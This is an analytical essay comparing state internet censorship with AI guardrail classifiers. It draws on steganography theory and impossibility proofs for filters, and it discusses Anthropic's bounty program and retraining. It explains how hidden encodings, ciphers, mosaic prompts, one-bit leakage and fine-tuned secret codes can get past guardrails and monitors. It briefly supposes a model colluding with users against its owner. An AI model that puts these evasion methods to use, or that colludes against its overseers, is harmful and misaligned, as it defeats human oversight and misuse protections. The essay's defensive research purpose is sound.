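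### Learning of failures and retraining

Neither censors nor AI developers get an automatic warning when their detectors miss something. Censors can learn a lot from circumvention tools, since developers have to distribute them widely to help many people. For example, the changes that defeated China's rules on random-looking traffic were in public code. Someone who invents an encoding for private use doesn't need to publish it, so an AI developer needs another way to find out about it.

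Bounties pay people to disclose attack methods they might otherwise keep or sell, and Anthropic required participants to document how they developed their attacks. But the payment rules affect what the developer learns. After Anthropic cut the rewards for methods that got answers to only a few questions, participants had less reason to report them, even though one answer may be enough for some users. Outside evaluators can look for failures that bounty hunters miss. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

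Developers can then retrain a classifier without waiting for thousands of real examples. Sharma and colleagues describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. The developers write or revise rules in ordinary language about what the classifier should permit and block.
2. A language model generates harmful and harmless examples that follow the rules.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples, and applies known methods of evading safeguards, alone and in combination.
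4. Another process gives a language model descriptions of known attacks and asks it to produce new ones.
5. The developers train the classifiers on the results, along with a separate collection of harmless requests.

A newly discovered encoding could become another transformation in the third step. Applying it to harmless examples as well would help the classifier learn to judge the content instead of blocking everything in that encoding. The process still depends on somebody discovering the encoding or a language model producing something close to it.

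An episode in summer 2026 gives a rough idea of how fast a developer can respond. On 14 June, *US order to Anthropic to shut down key AI models* (Wallis, 2026) reported a government order to cut off access to Anthropic's models on national security grounds. The models had returned by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), and Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique behind the restrictions "in over 99% of cases".

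About two and a half weeks passed between the order and the models' return, but Anthropic may have trained the classifier in much less time. The 99% figure covers a technique the developers already knew, so it is evidence of a quick repair but not of protection against the next technique. The figure also comes without a false positive rate.

China's censors left a known gap in their rules open for more than a year, apparently without much urgency. Anthropic had strong reasons to act quickly, because it had a government order and paying customers without access. Its speed may not be typical for a failure that a user keeps secret, because noticing the failure could take much longer than retraining.

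## Theory: why a censor and a guardrail face different limits

Retraining works only if the detector can tell the newly discovered messages from ordinary ones. It can't do this for some hidden messages, however many examples it trains on. Theorists have worked out what two parties need to hide messages that well. A user and a proxy can meet some of those conditions much more easily than a user and an AI model can, but a guardrail also has weaknesses that matter less for a censor.

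### How much a hidden message gives away

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) traces the formal problem to 1983, when Simmons described two prisoners planning an escape. A warden reads everything they send each other and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a code. The prisoners must hide that they are sending secret messages at all, which is harder than hiding what the messages say.

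In 1998 Christian Cachin turned the warden's problem into a statistical test. The warden sees a message and has to decide whether it came from the distribution of ordinary messages, C, or from the distribution of messages that carry hidden text, S. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between the two:

D = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible message x. C(x) is the probability that an ordinary sender writes x, and S(x) is the probability that someone hiding a message writes x. If C and S are identical, D is 0 and the warden can only guess. A system is ε-secure if D is at most ε bits.

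Suppose that 50% of ordinary messages and 56% of messages with hidden text have an even number of characters, and that the two kinds differ in no other way. Then D is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.56) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.44), or about 0.01 bits.

Nothing the warden does to a message can increase the relative entropy, and this limits both of his error rates together. If f is the false positive rate and m is the probability of missing a hidden message, then

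f log₂ [f / (1 − m)] + (1 − f) log₂ [(1 − f) / m] ≤ ε

With no false alarms, f is 0 and the formula reduces to

m ≥ 2^(−ε)

At 0.01 bits, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender misses at least 99.3% of hidden messages. If he accepts a false positive rate of 1%, he can catch at most about 2.7% of them.

The warden can detect hidden messages more easily as the same person sends more of them. The relative entropies of independent messages add up, so n messages provide n times as much evidence as one.

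| Messages, at 0.01 bits each | Total relative entropy | Lowest possible miss probability with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 0.993 |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.001 |

These figures are lower bounds, and a real warden may do much worse. In the character-count example, an ordinary sender could produce any sequence of odd and even lengths, so a warden who insisted on no false alarms would never catch anyone. He would do much better by accepting a few. If he flagged everyone who sent at least 540 even-length messages out of 1,000, he would wrongly flag about 0.6% of ordinary senders and miss about 10% of those hiding something.

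To keep the floor at 0.5 over 1,000 messages, a proxy's designer could afford to give away only 0.001 bits per message.

However, the bound only protects messages that resemble ordinary ones. A request in an obvious cipher looks very different from what most users write, so the relative entropy is very large and the floor is close to zero. The guardrail must still distinguish such a request from harmless text that it also cannot read.

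### What provable hiding assumes

Cachin's bound holds even for a warden with unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues considered a warden who can only do a feasible amount of computation. In their test, he first looks at as many ordinary messages as he likes. He then receives either more ordinary messages or messages carrying hidden texts of his own choosing, and has to say which. His advantage is

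advantage = |t − f|

where t is his true positive rate and f his false positive rate. The system is secure if no feasible warden has more than a negligible advantage.

Hopper and colleagues proved that such systems exist if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. The proof also requires the people communicating to share a secret key and to be able to draw samples from the true distribution of ordinary messages, given everything already sent.

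The sampling requirement is hard to meet. The researchers call their sampler "the weakest point of all our constructions" and stress that their proofs assume a perfect one. If the sampler is a person, they may be unable to write several independent versions of the next message, and a warden could exploit the resulting pattern. *Provably Secure Steganography*, the later journal version by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, lists the ability to sample as a necessary condition for secure hiding. SkypeMorph's designers had no such sampler for Skype calls. They reproduced the packet sizes but left out the control channel.

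Language models have made plausible text much easier to generate than it was in 2002, which helps someone trying to hide a message. But text that is plausible in general may still differ from what a particular person would write in a particular conversation.

The warden also needs to know what ordinary messages look like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that nobody has a reference distribution for the reasoning a language model writes out before answering, so the classical tests do not apply to it. The paper proposes judging a signal by its practical consequences instead, which would work even if the signal were statistically undetectable. An AI company can more easily establish what is ordinary for users' requests than for model reasoning, because it can collect ordinary requests in large numbers.

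### What full encryption does and does not promise

Developers built fully encrypted protocols for years before *Bytes to Schlep?* (Fenske and Johnson, 2024) precisely defined what those protocols should achieve. In its test, an observer chooses messages and receives either the protocol's output or the same number of truly random bytes. The protocol passes if no feasible observer can tell the two apart much more reliably than by guessing. In a stricter version, the observer can also tamper with the bytes and watch when the connection closes.

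This definition compares the traffic with random bytes, whereas Cachin's compares it with ordinary messages. A protocol can meet it perfectly and still stand out from ordinary traffic, and China's 2021 rules caught such protocols that way. The definition also leaves out timing and active probing. Message lengths need separate treatment. Fenske and Johnson designed protocols that can produce messages of any requested length, but they leave open which lengths a tool should choose.

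They also checked eight existing implementations. Nearly all passed the basic test, but none of those running over TCP fully passed the stricter one, mostly because of how they closed connections after an error. Every protocol also had a characteristic minimum message length, such as 35 bytes for Shadowsocks over TCP. A censor could use these details to tell one protocol from another without learning anything from the bytes themselves.

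Obfuscated OpenSSH, a modified remote-login program, was one of the failures on the basic test. In one mode, it sends the material for its encryption key openly at the start of the connection, where the censor can read it. It passed when the two ends had shared a key in advance.

### Who holds the secret

Explaining a cipher to a model is much like using the first mode of Obfuscated OpenSSH, because the explanation travels over the channel that the guardrail is inspecting.

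*Public key steganography*, a follow-up to the 2002 work, notes that in Cachin's framework and others like it, secure hiding is impossible for two parties who share no secret. A warden with unlimited computing power can then do anything the recipient can, so he can run the recipient's decoding method on every message to check for a hidden message.

A proxy and its user share a key, which they exchange out of the censor's sight. Without that key, even a censor who knows exactly how the software works cannot decode their traffic.

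A model has no comparable private channel to the user. It can learn an encoding from its original training data, a customer's fine-tuning examples, or the conversation. A company that trained the model itself can inspect all three. It also has the weights, so it can run the model on any suspicious request and observe every step of the calculation. The company therefore has all the information it needs to read whatever the model reads.

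A company can have this information without understanding it. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights like a codebook, and fine-tuning data in cipher may look meaningless to the person checking it. The company's advantage is also smaller if someone else trained the model, because the company may not have the training data and the original developer could have taught the model a secret code that only certain users know.

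Secrecy therefore limits a guardrail less than it limits a censor facing a proxy, at least when the company trained its own model. The guardrail is still limited by the resources needed to use the information.

### A guard weaker than the model

Guardrails have to run quickly and use little compute. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters that must accept or reject a request after fairly shallow analysis, while the model may then reason about it at length. The model could therefore handle a request that is too difficult for the filter to interpret.

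Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that in some cases no filter can overcome this gap. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Its developers can query the model while training the filter, but once in use the filter does not have full access to the model's architecture and weights.
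- The filter has to accept most innocent requests, and there are many different innocent requests.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

Under these assumptions, for some models, someone can write harmful requests that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones. More training data would not help, because the filter lacks the computing time to uncover the difference, although the model has enough.

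The researchers also considered a model that shares a secret key with malicious users. The filter then fails even if it is more powerful than the model, as long as it cannot break standard cryptography. The proxy is in the same situation, which requires a model that cooperates with the user against the model's owner.

Another theorem covers filters that see both the request and the answer. It holds even if the filter runs longer than the model, but only when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues' example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are closer to that easy case, so this theorem is less relevant to them than the one about requests.

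Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Their proof supports the first claim by showing that no general method of external filtering works for every possible model. It doesn't show that a particular commercial model can be attacked this way, because they constructed the model in their main theorem for the proof. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived.

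They reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses become real ones. In 2016, for instance, someone stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

The underlying gap between a guard and the model it guards is easier to find in practice than the theorem's hidden puzzles. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 guarded Claude Opus 4. A developer can narrow this gap by paying for a better guard, but a censor without the key to a well-designed proxy cannot buy enough computing power to read its traffic.

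### Judging an answer by itself

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) reached a different impossibility result that does not depend on the guard being weak. It assumed that a model can follow instructions to rewrite its answer in a reversible form, and that the user knows how to reverse it. It also assumed that a rewritten answer is forbidden if the user can recover a forbidden answer from it.

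If a filter sees only the answer and doesn't know how the user plans to rewrite it, any harmless-looking text could be a forbidden text in another form. A filter that permits any text at all then has to permit every text, so the only way to never let forbidden content through is to block everything.

The theorem limits what a filter can decide with certainty. A soup recipe could be an encoded recipe for a poison, but it almost never is, so a guardrail that works with probabilities can let it through. Virus scanners and spam filters are useful for the same reason, even though neither can be perfect. The theorem still means that no amount of training will make a filter that checks only the answer reliable against unfamiliar encodings.

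Glukhov and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to guardrails. The theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is of a forbidden kind. If a model can receive and write programs, no guard can judge all of them correctly. The researchers note that the theorem does not technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

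*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) calls a guardrail exact if it stops every forbidden output and preserves every legitimate one. The paper argues that no general assurance of exactness is possible, even when the guard is itself a language model. It adds that "none of this shows that guardrails are ineffective". A company can still measure how often a guardrail fails and decide whether that is often enough to matter.

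### The price of one miss

How often is too often depends on what a miss costs. Let p be the probability that a suspicious item is forbidden, L the cost of letting a forbidden item through, and c the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Allowing the item has an expected cost of pL, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > c / (c + L)

If a miss does half as much harm as a mistaken block, the operator should block only items that are more than 67% likely to be forbidden. If a miss does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1%. If it does a million times as much, the threshold is about one in a million, and the operator might be justified in blocking nearly everything it cannot read.

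A censor usually deals with small harms that add up. One person reading a banned news site does little damage to a government that has kept most people away from it, so the censor can judge its system by the share of users it stops. It also doesn't have to stop every user immediately, since someone who gets through today may fail tomorrow. China relied on this when it blocked only a sample of suspicious connections.

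Fenske and Johnson note that fully encrypted protocols remained effective and popular in 2024, even though methods to identify and block them existed. This is consistent with the idea that censors tolerate leaks, but they may have had other reasons for not acting, as with the gap that China left open.

A company guarding against catastrophic misuse has much less room for error than a government censor. If a single success could help someone cause mass casualties, stopping 99% of attempts may not be enough. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI means accepting some fixed chance of disaster, and Anthropic's pause on general releases is consistent with treating misses as very serious. Governments seldom face a similar decision about whether to delay internet access until their filters are ready.

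A guardrail's miss can let through one forbidden answer or a whole series of them. Dangerous projects usually require many correct answers, which is why Anthropic's trials concentrated on methods that work repeatedly. If a guardrail missed 10% of requests and each miss were independent, the chance of getting ten forbidden answers in a row would be one in ten billion. If the same 10% came from encodings that either always worked or never did, the chance would be one in ten. Novel encodings are likely closer to the second case, because a guardrail that cannot decode the first request probably cannot decode the tenth.

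Most forbidden requests to an AI model are also far less serious than requests for help with a weapons project. A company can tolerate some of them getting through, as a censor does, and blocking them at a strict threshold would mainly inconvenience its customers.

### Replies to the impossibility results

A company could use a guard as capable as the model. This would remove the computing gap in the main theorem by Ball and colleagues, but it would take considerable computing power, since a guard of equal size would have to process everything the model does. Ball and colleagues object that somebody would have to make sure the guard itself was safe, and that a company with such a capable and trustworthy system could use it instead of the untrusted model.

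Those objections are strongest when the model itself may be working against its owner, rather than when a customer is misusing it. A model that can be tricked into answering a request may still report honestly what the request means when the company asks it separately. Users can also try to mislead the guard, so using a copy of the model with the same blind spots would add less protection than its size suggests.

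Another reply is to look inside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards miss important information because they cannot see the model's internal states. It also says that an attack has already succeeded by the time an external filter checks the response. The attack has succeeded against the model at that point, but the filter can still stop the answer from reaching the user.

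Activation probes fall outside the assumptions of both impossibility papers. Ball and colleagues limit the filter's access to the model, and Glukhov and colleagues say they did not consider methods that use internal representations. If the model spends a long time decoding a hidden request, a probe that reads the model's activations afterwards does not have to repeat that computation.

The model computes its answer from its activations, so the activations must contain at least as much information about the hidden request as the answer does. A simple probe may still miss that information if it looks for harm in the form it takes in plain text and the model represents the encoded version differently. Measured accuracy has ranged from nearly perfect on familiar ciphers to no better than guessing on a new family. Glukhov and colleagues warn that reliable guarantees for such methods could be hard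 to establish.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the all-or-nothing result about answers doesn't apply to a guard that judges the whole exchange. If the request explains how to rewrite the answer, a guard that reads both has the instructions for reversing it. But if the model learned the encoding during fine-tuning, the guard has no instructions to follow, no matter how capable it is.

An AI company could also rephrase a request before the model sees it, instead of judging the original text. Postal censors in the Second World War did something similar when they sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random to destroy any hidden message. Hopper and colleagues observe that a warden who can replace every message with a fresh ordinary one can always destroy the hidden text, so they prove robust hiding only against a warden who is limited in how much he can change.

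Ball and colleagues found a similar limit for filters that rewrite requests. If a watermark in text can survive a certain kind of editing, then for some models a hidden instruction can survive it too. Heavier editing would remove more hidden instructions, but it would also damage legitimate requests. For example, someone who asks a model to find an error in a program needs the model to receive the program exactly as written.

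### Separate requests and downloaded models

Each of these defences examines a single request or conversation. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user gets harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. Their example is malicious software whose individual functions all have ordinary uses. No decoding is necessary, and even a guard that interpreted every word correctly would have no good reason to refuse any single piece.

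The user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. That rules out many people without expertise, but the most dangerous users may have it. The researchers also show that, in the extreme case, a filter that permits just two answers can leak forbidden text one bit at a time. A text of 3,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 24,000 requests. A company that monitors accounts should notice that many requests, but it might not notice five or six well-chosen ones, especially if the user spread them over several accounts or companies.

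Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring to limit the damage from undetected failures. Anthropic's separate version of its model for verified organisations is an example of access control. These measures can reduce the risk from mosaic prompts, but they don't make the individual pieces easier to recognise.

Users who download a model's weights can avoid the guardrail altogether. They run the model on their own computers, so the developer cannot see the request, the answer, the activations or the account's history. The user gains the advantages the developer had from controlling the model, and doesn't need an encoding because nobody else is reading the conversation. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the user can change by training the model further. A censor, by contrast, still controls the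 border that the proxy's traffic has to cross.
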